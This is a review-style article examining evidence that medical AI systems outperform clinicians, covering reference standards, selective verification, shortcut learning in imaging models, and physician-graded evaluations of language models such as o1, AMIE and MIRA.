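Bhave, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning to detect left ventricular structural abnormalities in chest X-rays*, used echocardiograms, which are ultrasound scans of the heart, as their outside truth. Each patient had an echocardiogram within 12 months before or after the X-ray. They looked for two problems in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber: a severely thickened wall and an enlarged chamber. The wall counted as severely thickened if it measured more than 1.5 cm in men or 1.4 cm in women, and the chamber counted as enlarged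 if it was more than 5.9 cm across in men or 5.3 cm in women.

The researchers trained the model on these measurements, not on radiologists' labels, so it was not trained to reproduce radiologists' habits. They then compared it with 15 radiologists on 408 X-rays, 136 of which came from patients with at least one of the two problems. The radiologists' consensus vote had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 73%. At the same specificity, the model's sensitivity was 71%. The model also had a higher sensitivity than each individual radiologist when compared at that radiologist's specificity.

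The model's lead over the consensus vote is about seven patients, and the study reports no confidence interval for it. Suppose the model found 20 patients whom the panel missed and the panel found 13 whom the model missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time. The model looks better when the two are matched on sensitivity instead, with about 53 false alarms compared with about 73 for the panel.

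A larger problem is that the radiologists and the model had different tasks. The researchers asked the radiologists to mark cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, as they would in routine practice, whereas the model had learned to predict wall thickness and chamber size. A wall can thicken without making the heart's outline much larger, so a radiologist could correctly call a heart normal in size and still miss a case. Bhave and colleagues tried to narrow the difference by telling the radiologists what the comparison was about and excluding two other conditions that can make the heart look large. But they acknowledge that radiologists have no formal training in diagnosing abnormal wall thickness or chamber size from an X-ray, and they describe cardiomegaly as a poor predictor of heart disease.

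The study therefore shows that an X-ray contains information about the left ventricle that the usual judgment of heart size doesn't capture. It doesn't show that the model is better than radiologists at recognizing an enlarged heart, or that it would outperform radiologists who had practiced on thousands of X-rays paired with echocardiogram results.

### Breast cancers found up to three years later

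In a much larger comparison, from breast screening, the experts and the AI had the same task. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and further readers arbitrate when the two disagree or, in some services, whenever either wants to recall the woman for tests. The final decision therefore combines the judgments of several experts. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared this decision with that of Google's AI system for 115,973 women from five screening services. Many of the researchers work at Google. A woman counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, long enough to include her next routine screen.

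The AI had significantly higher sensitivity than the first reader, the second reader and the final decision. For invasive cancers, it flagged 54% and the final decision 46%. The published rates give these approximate counts for all cancers:

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by AI | Recalled by the services |
|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 876 | 800 | 876 |
| Between screens or at the next screen | 1,125 | 282 | 55 |
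| Total | 2,001 | 1,082 | 931 |

This is good evidence that the AI was more sensitive than a panel's combined answer, but it would also have recalled 6.5% of the women, compared with the services' 4.0%. It would have found about 150 more cancers, with about 2,900 more recalls. The study called the AI's specificity "noninferior" because it was less than five percentage points lower. The services classified more women correctly, about 96% compared with 94%, because nearly all the women were healthy and the AI gave more of them false alarms. Whether the AI did better overall depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional cancer found.

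This trade-off is mostly absent among women attending their first screen. The AI recalled 7.1% of them, compared with 8.5% for the final decision, and still had the highest detection rate. But its lead in detection over the first reader could be due to chance, since the confidence interval just includes zero.

Some of the AI's extra detections were also in the wrong place. Among the later cancers it flagged, the AI marked the precise site in 58% of those that appeared between screens and 53% of those found at the next screen. If only these correctly located later cancers counted, its total would fall from 1,082 to about 950, barely above the services' 931. This comparison is biased against the AI, because the readers' marks were not available to make a similar deduction, and tests after a recall might find a tumor that the AI had marked wrongly. But it suggests that part of the AI's measured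 lead came from identifying women at higher risk rather than detecting their tumors.

The balance between cancers detected and false alarms can also shift after a study. When the researchers ran the system silently at two of the services in 2023 and 2024, thresholds based on older images produced recall rates of 11.3% and 12.3%, so the researchers had to reset the thresholds.

### When the experts decide who gets tested

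Outside truth is often available only for patients already suspected of having the disease, a problem called selective verification. If the experts' own suspicion determines who gets a biopsy, the cases they miss can go unrecorded.

In the breast cancer table, the 876 cancers found at this screen are, by definition, ones that the services recalled. If only those cancers counted, the services would have a sensitivity of 100% and the AI 91.3%. Following the women for 39 months adds the cancers that the services missed, and the AI then has the higher sensitivity.

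*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking with a different system in Norway. Double reading caught 76.7% of cancers while recalling 3.2% of women, but the 3% of examinations that the AI scored as most suspicious contained only 67.0%. The researchers counted cancers that appeared within two years of a screen but not those found at the next screen, which made up most of the later cancers in the UK study. This gave the AI less opportunity to outperform double reading, but it doesn't show that the AI was better.

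Even long follow-up leaves some bias against the AI, because some tumors grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. If the readers flag one, a biopsy confirms it and they get credit, but if only the AI flags it, nobody takes a biopsy and it may always count as a false alarm.

The problem is more severe in *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues, 2025), a study of MRI scans. Radiologists supported by a team of other specialists had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 73%, compared with 95% and 67% for the AI. But 115 of the 252 patients never had a biopsy, because the radiologists had read their scans as negative, and the study assumed that all 115 were free of significant cancer. Most had blood test results that made this plausible, but any cancer the radiologists missed in this group would have counted as a success for them and, if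 the AI flagged it, as an error for the AI. Four such cancers flagged by the AI would have been enough to put it ahead on sensitivity.

Those 115 patients also account for most of the radiologists' specificity. Among the 59 patients whose biopsies found no significant cancer, the radiologists had cleared only about 12, or 20%. In *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026), where every patient had a biopsy, specificity was 20.9% for the radiologists and 37.2% for the AI. Restricting a study to patients with biopsies therefore creates a bias in the other direction, because it removes healthy patients whom radiologists correctly cleared and keeps those they suspected of having cancer.

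A fairer design would also test patients whom only the AI flagged. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) partly does this by sending the cases the AI rated most suspicious to the readers' consensus meeting. But if the readers recommend no further tests, the case counts as negative, so their judgment still sets the reference standard for that case.

Readers sometimes dismiss correct warnings from the AI. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had pairs of readers arbitrate cases from two of the UK services, where the later diagnoses were already known. The readers overruled the AI on 2,307 women without cancer and 93 women with cancer. In at least 44 of the 93, the AI had marked the right spot. A study that used the readers' verdict as its reference standard would have wrongly recorded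 all 93 as AI errors. It would have correctly recorded the other 2,307 as errors, which is why dismissing an AI's warnings can seem reasonable.

### Errors in the outside truth

Pathology also depends on an expert's judgment, because a pathologist has to decide whether the tissue is cancer and how aggressive it is. In the study by Giganti and colleagues, cancers of the lowest grade counted as negative and those of any higher grade as positive. Of the 96 positive tumors, 58 were just one grade above the lowest, so another pathologist might have classified some of them differently. A biopsy needle can also miss the tumor.

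Such errors are less damaging than a panel's, because a pathologist looking at tissue has little reason to make the same mistakes as a radiologist looking at a scan. If the errors are independent of both the AI's and the panel's, they narrow the measured gap between the two but don't reverse it, as in the earlier arithmetic.

However, outside measurements can favor the AI if they aren't independent of it. A model trained on such measurements may learn the habits of the people who made them, which the radiologists have no chance to do. In the heart study, the model's area under the curve for detecting a thickened wall fell from 0.79 at the hospital that supplied its training data to 0.67 at another. Bhave and colleagues list differences in how hospitals read echocardiograms, in patients, and in equipment as possible reasons.

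Treatment can also change the outcome that researchers use as truth. Suppose 100 patients will have a stroke unless someone intervenes. Doctors flag 60 of them, and an AI that nobody consults also flags 60, including 40 of the same patients. Treatment then prevents half of the strokes among the patients whom the doctors flagged. Of the 70 strokes that still occur, the doctors had predicted 30 and the AI 40, so the doctors' sensitivity appears to be 43% and the AI's 57%, when both were really 60%. This matters less for cancer, because doctors usually biopsy the tumor before treatment begins. It could affect the heart study, where treatment might have changed the heart in the months between the two tests.

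### Which experts the AI has beaten

Researchers can test a panel's combined answer against outside truth, but many studies test only individual experts this way. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* describes a large study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans in which the AI had an area under the curve of 0.92. The pool of 68 radiologists had 0.88, a figure that summarizes their individual readings rather than a vote.

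Experts in these studies also often work without information they would normally have. The Korean radiologists knew nothing about the patients. In the heart study, the model received each patient's age and sex along with the X-ray, although these two facts alone predicted the heart problems poorly.

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024), an international study, compared an AI system with radiologists both in a test and in routine practice. In the test, the AI's area under the curve was 0.91 and the pooled radiologists' was 0.86, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. But the AI failed to show noninferiority to the readings that radiologists had made in routine practice, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*. Saha told UroToday,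 in *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI*, that the radiologists in the test had no patient history and could not consult colleagues, and that the AI had missed the routine-practice target by half a percentage point of specificity. The AI's lead in the test therefore depended partly on withholding information from the radiologists.

In the UK breast screening study, the experts had more information than the AI. They had made their decisions in routine practice and could compare a woman's mammogram with her earlier ones, which the AI doesn't analyze. Warren and colleagues asked readers about arbitrated cases that had earlier images, and the readers said those images had changed their decision in 60% of the cases. The AI's higher sensitivity therefore can't be explained by experts having less information than they normally do.

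## AI predictions of what clinicians cannot see in an image

In the studies described so far, the AI and the experts were mostly looking for the same diseases. Another argument starts from facts that clinicians can't read from an image. An eye doctor normally can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but the patient's record includes it. If an AI system can tell the patient's sex from the photograph, it outperforms the doctor at this task, and researchers can show this by checking its answers against patient records, without a panel.

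The reference standard includes no expert opinion, so errors shared by the system and a panel can't inflate the score. But the argument depends on clinicians doing no better than guessing, which researchers have usually assumed without testing.

### Sex and heart risk from photographs of the retina

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. About five in six came from EyePACS, a US service that screens people for diabetic eye disease, and the rest from UK Biobank, a large health study. The networks learned to predict facts from the patients' records. These are the results for 12,026 other UK Biobank patients, except for blood sugar, which the researchers tested on 999 EyePACS patients:

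| Fact in the record | Measure | Network | Without the image | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Area under the curve | 0.97 | 0.50 | |
| Current smoker | Area under the curve | 0.71 | 0.50 | |
| Age | Average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 | 74% |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 | 36% |
| Body mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 | 13% |
| Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) | Average error, percentage points | 1.39 | 1.67 | 9% |

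The network identified patients' sex very accurately, but its estimates of body mass index and blood sugar were only slightly better than using the average value for every patient.

The researchers also trained a network to predict major cardiac events within five years. Its area under the curve was 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. Combining the two also gave 0.72. The photographs therefore contained information about heart risk, but apparently none beyond what SCORE already provided. With only 105 events among the test patients, the study could have missed a small improvement.

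Poplin and colleagues asked three ophthalmologists to interpret maps of the image areas that influenced each prediction, without telling them what the prediction was. They did not ask any eye doctors to guess anyone's sex or age. The ophthalmologists found the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, highlighted in 78% of the maps for sex, and blood vessels in 98% of those for systolic blood pressure. The maps came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so they may not show what the main networks used.

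*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports that other researchers have since predicted body composition and creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from images of the retina. It also describes a network for high blood pressure that had an area under the curve of only 0.65.

### Self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients. The networks distinguished Black patients from others with an area under the curve of 0.98 or 0.99 on new patients from the same collection and between 0.96 and 0.98 on the other collections. A network for chest CT scans scored 0.96 on its own collection and 0.87 and 0.90 on two others. For mammograms,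 the figure was 0.81.

The researchers tested whether average differences between racial groups could explain these results. Body mass index alone predicted race with an area under the curve of 0.55, and the patients' recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, which are mostly bone, left the network's score at about 0.95. But a network trained on data with the same distribution of disease in each group scored lower, at 0.75. Patterns of disease may therefore contribute more than the other results suggest, although balancing a dataset can also lower the score by leaving fewer images to learn from.

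They then degraded the chest X-rays. An earlier version of the study, by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, gives the figures for dividing each image into nine squares:

| Change to the image | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Reduced to 160 by 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Reduced to 4 by 4 pixels | Above chance |
| Noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
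| Most influential areas covered | 0.67 or higher |
| One of nine squares removed | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Only one of nine squares kept | 0.60 to 0.88 |

Another test used a filter that removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture. The networks still predicted race well from filtered images that the radiologists among the authors could not recognize as X-rays. The signal seems to be almost everywhere in the image and at every level of detail, so it is hard to link to any particular part of the body.

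Gichoya and colleagues describe a "widely held, but tacit, belief" among radiologists that identifying race from medical images is almost impossible. They did not test this belief by asking radiologists to guess race from ordinary X-rays.

Later results are mixed. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, didn't carry over well to other institutions, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. A table of vital signs contains no fine visual detail, so these models succeeded by combining measurements that clinicians already have.

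### Atrial fibrillation from a normal heart tracing

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. It often comes and goes, and between episodes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can look normal. Attia and colleagues (2019) trained a network to identify people with the condition from ten-second ECGs recorded in normal rhythm. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases* reports that the training data contained nearly 500,000 ECGs. The labels depended on whether each patient's other ECGs had recorded the irregular rhythm.

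In the test group, 3,051 patients (8.4%) had documented atrial fibrillation. *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of Machine Learning* reports that the network had an area under the curve of 0.87, a sensitivity of 79.0% and a specificity of 79.5%. At those rates, it would have flagged about 2,400 patients with the condition and about 6,800 without it, so only one in four flagged patients had atrial fibrillation on record. The true proportion may be higher, because some patients' episodes probably went unrecorded.

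*How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* describes a later trial by Noseworthy and colleagues that followed patients after the network had made its predictions. About 1,000 people at risk of stroke wore a heart monitor for up to 30 days. The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 people the network had rated high risk (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 it had rated low risk (1.6%). Both groups wore monitors, so closer observation can't explain the difference. The trial also found more cases in the high-risk group than usual care did (10.6% compared with 3.6%), but part of that gain presumably came from the monitors.

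As with the retina and race, the claim that clinicians can't do this is an assumption, though a more reasonable one here because the irregular rhythm is absent from the recording. But clinicians can estimate who has atrial fibrillation from a patient's age, weight, blood pressure and medical history, which a score called CHARGE-AF combines. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* (Tarabanis, Koesmahargyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a new network with that score. In a conference abstract on the same work, which drew on 157,192 ECGs, Tarabanis and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what value such networks add to established scores. Khurshid and colleagues had earlier found that an ECG network helped the score predict atrial fibrillation over five years.

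Disease in the muscle of the heart's upper chambers may leave faint traces in the ECG between episodes of atrial fibrillation, which would plausibly explain the AI's predictions, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for Atrial Fibrillation*. But Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, found that detection worked especially well when they included ECGs taken after an episode. The episodes may have changed the heart, or the network may partly have detected the effects of drugs prescribed for the condition. Researchers are still investigating why some patients with documented atrial fibrillation get low scores, according to *Clinical and Echocardiographic Factors Associated With AI‐Estimated Atrial Fibrillation Likelihood* (2026).

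### Knee pain and the choice of label

Radiologists use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade to rate knee arthritis from X-rays. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021; results in slides published by the US National Academies) tested the second explanation. They trained a network on 25,049 X-rays to predict the pain patients reported in each knee, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients.

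On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among knees with the same radiographic grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Adjusting instead for the network's prediction cut the gap by 43%, to 6.1 points. The network's prediction accounted for 16% of the variation in pain between knees and the grade for 10%, so neither explained most of it.

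The network was an ordinary type, and it used the same sort of image the radiologists had looked at, but it was trained to predict patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades. A network trained on the grades would have learned to reproduce them and so miss whatever they leave out, while training on pain rewarded the network for using anything in the image that correlates with pain. Hospitals have vast numbers of X-rays with a radiologist's reading, but few with a record of how much pain the patient is in.

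Labels also explain much of the other results. The retinal networks could learn to recognize sex because each photograph was labeled with the patient's sex, just as the X-rays in the study of the heart's left ventricle were labeled with ultrasound measurements. Clinicians rarely get such feedback. Eye doctors don't guess the sex of 280,000 patients from their retinas and learn the answer each time. The results therefore compare a system that has had a great deal of practice at a task with people who have had almost none, and they don't show that the system has sharper vision.

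In the pain study, Pierson and colleagues found that the network predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, so it must have learned something besides race. This matters because a network could identify each patient's race and simply predict that group's average pain. Adjusting for those predictions would remove the entire racial gap but reveal nothing about knees.

Pierson and colleagues also trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade did. They attribute the improvement to the diversity of the training data, which is plausible if some causes of pain are more common in Black patients' knees. However, part of the improvement might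 come from the networks recognizing race.

### Predicting beer and beans from knee X-rays

Pierson and colleagues took their X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public collection. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the same collection to train networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, a deliberately absurd task. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an area under the curve of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers attribute these results to shortcuts, features that predict the label in the data without reflecting the condition of interest. They rule out chance and also reject the idea that knees contain hidden information about diet, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

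The hospital where the X-ray was taken is an obvious candidate. In a separate study of this collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted with more than 95% accuracy which clinical center had taken an X-ray. They also found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed between centers.

Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 30% of patients at the first hospital avoid beer, compared with 60% at the second. A network that can identify only the hospital, perhaps from the scanner's contrast or the position of a marker, can rate everyone at the second hospital as more likely to avoid beer. Its area under the curve would be 0.65, even though it couldn't distinguish patients who avoid beer from those who drink it within either hospital.

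A shortcut can also come from the patient's body. If women in the collection avoided beer more often than men, a network that could tell women's knees from men's would predict beer drinking from real anatomy. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on chest X-rays, warns that networks can estimate age, sex and body size, and that this biases their predictions when a condition is more common in one group. Medical devices can be shortcuts too. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) cites systems that used chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax, although a drain shows that doctors have already found and treated it.

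Hill and colleagues had little success blocking these shortcuts. When they removed differences between sites or manufacturers, the networks relied on other patterns and could even predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the burden of proof "just goes way up" when researchers use such models to discover new patterns. But Hill and colleagues also point out that a network's ability to learn a shortcut doesn't prove it used that shortcut for another task.

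The strength of a prediction gives some idea of whether a shortcut could explain it. To reach 0.97 for sex just by identifying which of two equally large hospitals an image came from, a network would need one hospital to have about 97% women and the other about 3%. A split like that is unlikely in UK Biobank, so the retina almost certainly differs between men and women. The smoking result is less secure because, at 0.71, it is slightly weaker than the prediction of beer drinking from knee images, and the network's ability to predict age and sex might account for some of it.

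### How to distinguish a bodily signal from a shortcut

Researchers usually begin by testing the system at new hospitals, where quirks of the original scanners should no longer help. The networks that predicted race from chest X-rays passed this test, but those for heart ultrasound did not. Some shortcuts, however, exist at every hospital. For instance, very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. A study of X-ray systems for COVID-19, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that most of the systems' performance came from shortcuts and warned that testing on outside data may not expose them.

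Matched comparisons can rule out particular explanations. In the beer example, comparing each abstainer with a drinker from the same hospital would reduce the network's area under the curve to 0.5. Gichoya and colleagues used a similar check, training networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and the networks could still predict race. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, showed why such checks need to cover how the hospital treated the patient as well as who the patient was. Matching works only for differences that researchers have thought of and recorded, and the experiments with beer and beans suggest that other differences will often remain.

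Researchers can mask parts of an image to test where a network gets its information. If it can still diagnose a lung disease with the lungs covered, it is probably using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but none in photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The glaucoma networks might still have used the wrong feature in the right part of the eye. Masking is also hard to interpret when the signal is spread across the image. For example, networks could predict race from most single squares of an X-ray, which might reflect either a difference in tissue throughout the chest or a difference in how the whole image was processed.

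Using the system on new patients, as in the atrial fibrillation trial, tests whether its predictions come true. It also avoids selective verification if researchers look for the condition in people the system rated as low risk. However, a prospective trial doesn't show what the system detected. If the network had only recognized older people, the monitors would still have found more atrial fibrillation in the group it flagged. That might be useful enough for a hospital choosing whom to monitor, but the hospital could then use age instead of the network.

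Teaching clinicians to see the feature the network uses would give much stronger evidence. Researchers would need to identify the feature, describe it to clinicians and have them look for it in images from a clinic that supplied none of the training data. The maps from Poplin and colleagues suggest starting with the optic disc. If eye doctors learned to tell men's retinas from women's by the disc's appearance, that would confirm that the signal comes from the eye and would also reduce the AI's advantage over them. Neither Gichoya and colleagues nor Pierson and colleagues could identify a feature to teach.

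### Why hidden information doesn't imply better diagnosis

At least some of these predictions show that medical images hold information that experts don't use, but that doesn't mean AI is better at the diagnoses experts do make. Eye doctors spend years learning to recognize diabetic damage but have no reason to learn to recognize sex from a retina. A network's score of 0.97 at predicting sex is therefore very little evidence of how accurately it detects diabetic damage, and the same training produced only weak estimates of blood sugar.

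Extra information can even make a diagnosis worse. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The new layer identified Black patients with an area under the curve of 0.86, so the frozen network had picked up information about race while learning to detect disease. If the doctors who labeled the training images had missed a disease more often in Black patients, such a network could learn to classify Black patients as healthy more often.

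Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray systems wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male patients, although their study doesn't show that recognizing race was the cause. A radiologist who can't see a patient's race in an X-ray could not easily notice that the system was using it. To find out, a hospital would have to check the system's results against independent evidence of the patients' diagnoses and measure its errors in each racial group.

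## Superhuman claims for language models graded by physicians

The systems discussed so far gave answers such as "present", "absent" or a number, which researchers could compare with a reference automatically. Language models can return a list of possible diagnoses or a treatment plan, and someone, usually a physician, has to judge whether the text is right.

Suppose a patient turned out to have heart failure caused by a leaking valve, and the model's list includes "heart failure". One grader may accept this and another may call it incomplete, so opinion affects the score even when nobody disputes the diagnosis. Opinion matters more for treatment plans, because a patient receives only one plan and nobody learns what would have happened under another.

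### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024 that works through a problem before answering. They ran six experiments, the first five with an early version called o1-preview:

| Experiment | What set the right answer | Agreement between graders | Model | Physicians |
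|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published diagnostic puzzles | The published diagnosis | 84%, kappa 0.66 | Correct diagnosis listed in 78.3% | Did worse on the 101 cases with a comparison |
| 20 teaching cases in four stages | A 10-point scale for written reasoning | 99%, kappa 0.89 | 78 of 80 perfect scores | 28 of 80 perfect scores |
| 5 cases about treatment decisions | A scoring rubric from 25 experts | Kappa 0.71 | 89% of points | 34% of points |
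| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | A rubric from an earlier study | Kappa 0.42 | 97% of points | 74% of points |
| 5 questions about probabilities | An expert panel using published research | No grading needed | About the same as GPT-4, an older model | Estimates varied much more |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Two physicians' review of the full record | 54%, kappa 0.51 | 67.1% correct or very close | 55.3% and 50.0% |

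Only the emergency experiment was blinded. In the other graded experiments, two physicians scored the model's answers, and the researchers compared those scores with the ones physicians had received in earlier studies. If the new graders were more generous than the earlier ones, the comparison favored the model.

The puzzles come from a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, whose answers are usually established by pathology or another decisive test. Two physician authors scored each of the model's lists from 0 to 5 and resolved disagreements by discussion. The model listed the right diagnosis first in 52% of cases.

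The model might have seen some of these cases in training. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference, but the percentages imply that only about 34 cases were in the later group, so the true drop could be more than 20 percentage points or zero.

The graders also scored the model's plans for which tests to order next. A plan earned two points if it was nearly identical to what the patient's doctors had done, and one point if it would have helped in another way. A plan with a faster or safer test that the doctors hadn't considered could therefore earn only one point. Of the model's plans, 87.5% earned two points.

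The scale for the teaching cases measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so a system that writes fluently has an advantage over busy doctors. A perfect score doesn't mean the diagnosis is right. Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in the first list of possible diagnoses. On that measure, the model was not significantly better than attending physicians, residents or GPT-4.

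On the six diagnostic cases, the model scored an estimated 20.2 points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9). Six cases were too few to show that the model was better, despite medians of 97% for the model and 74% for the physicians.

### The emergency patients

The emergency experiment is the most informative of the six. The researchers randomly selected patients who had come to a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and whom doctors had then admitted. The o1 model, another OpenAI model called GPT-4o and two attending internists read the same text from each patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. They did this with the information available at three stages. These are the shares of lists with a correct or very close diagnosis, with the number of patients that each percentage implies:

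| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better physician at triage and two more at admission. Brodeur and colleagues report significant differences only at the first two stages. By the later stages, the text also contained the treating doctors' assessments, so o1 and the physicians were partly building on another doctor's diagnosis.

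In the preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two of the authors, both internists, read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, decided on the final diagnosis, and then graded the lists of diagnoses. Later scans, laboratory results and follow-up gave them evidence that neither o1 nor the competing physicians had, which makes their answers much better than a panel's guess at triage. But a condition that the hospital never discovered would be missing from the record, and anyone who suspected it would lose marks.

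To hide who had written each list, the researchers reduced it to plain disease names and used a language model to spell out abbreviations. They call the blinding successful because the first grader correctly identified the source of only 15.2% of the lists and the second only 3.1%. These figures are low mainly because the graders usually answered "can't tell". The first grader guessed on 16.4% of the lists and was right about 93% of the time. The second grader's guesses were right about 55% of the time, close to chance. The first grader's accuracy leaves some room for bias, though the second grader, who could rarely tell the source, had a say in every disputed score.

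The two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. Only two physicians competed, so the results give little idea of how physicians in general would have done.

### What changed between the preprint and the journal

The preprint claimed "superhuman performance" in its title and conclusion. The published paper no longer uses the word "superhuman" and concludes that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". This claim is narrower, because a test can become too easy for a model that is no better than doctors at their work.

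The number of patients in the emergency experiment also fell from 79 to 76, and the researchers collected three answers per treatment case instead of one. The model's median score on the treatment cases rose from 86% to 89%, and the confidence interval for its lead over physicians narrowed from 31.7–66.3 points to 38.3–58.5. Repeating the same five cases gives a steadier estimate of how the model does on them but adds little information about how it does on others.

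The published paper adds a comparison with physicians on the 101 puzzles. It also adds a warning that emergency doctors often have to decide where to send a patient and what to do immediately, rather than name the disease. The preprint included a warning that the model's long answers might have raised its scores, but the published paper's list of limitations no longer includes it.

### Patient actors and a simulated hospital

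In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), Liévin and colleagues compared Google's AMIE, a system that talks to patients, with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. In each scenario, a trained actor had three visits by text chat with AMIE and three with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physicians could consult clinical guidelines. Specialists judged the results.

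They rated the overall plan after the first visit as appropriate in 95% of AMIE's cases and 72% of the physicians', according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. AMIE only matched the physicians on overall management reasoning but did better on precision and on following guidelines, according to Nature Asia. The researchers had designed the scenarios to reflect British guidelines, and part of AMIE's software checks each case against guidelines. This is good evidence that AMIE applies guidelines more closely than physicians do, but the study had no real patients, so it could not show whose plans led to better recovery.

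Diagnosis is easier to score in such a trial because each actor plays a patient with a known disease. In an earlier trial of AMIE by Tu and colleagues, the system's first diagnosis was right in 78% of scenarios, compared with 66% for 20 primary care physicians. The preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) reports that specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 28 of 32 measures. There was no significant difference on the other four, which bear most directly on safety: avoiding inappropriate treatments, not making things up, giving suitable advice about follow-up, and giving suitable advice about when to seek more urgent care.

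*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Ferber et al., 2026) tests MIRA, an AI system that works inside a simulated hospital record, where it can question the patient, order tests and prescribe treatment. A second AI system plays the patient, using information from the record. MIRA and physicians worked through 311 emergency cases drawn from real patients' records and covering eight diagnoses. The Decoder reports that MIRA's answer matched the diagnosis documented in the dataset in 87.8% of cases, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of residents and specialists.

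The simulated patients may have been easier to diagnose than real ones. According to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, their dialogue came from discharge summaries. Doctors write these summaries when they already know the diagnosis, so they tend to include the symptoms that turned out to matter and leave out irrelevant ones.

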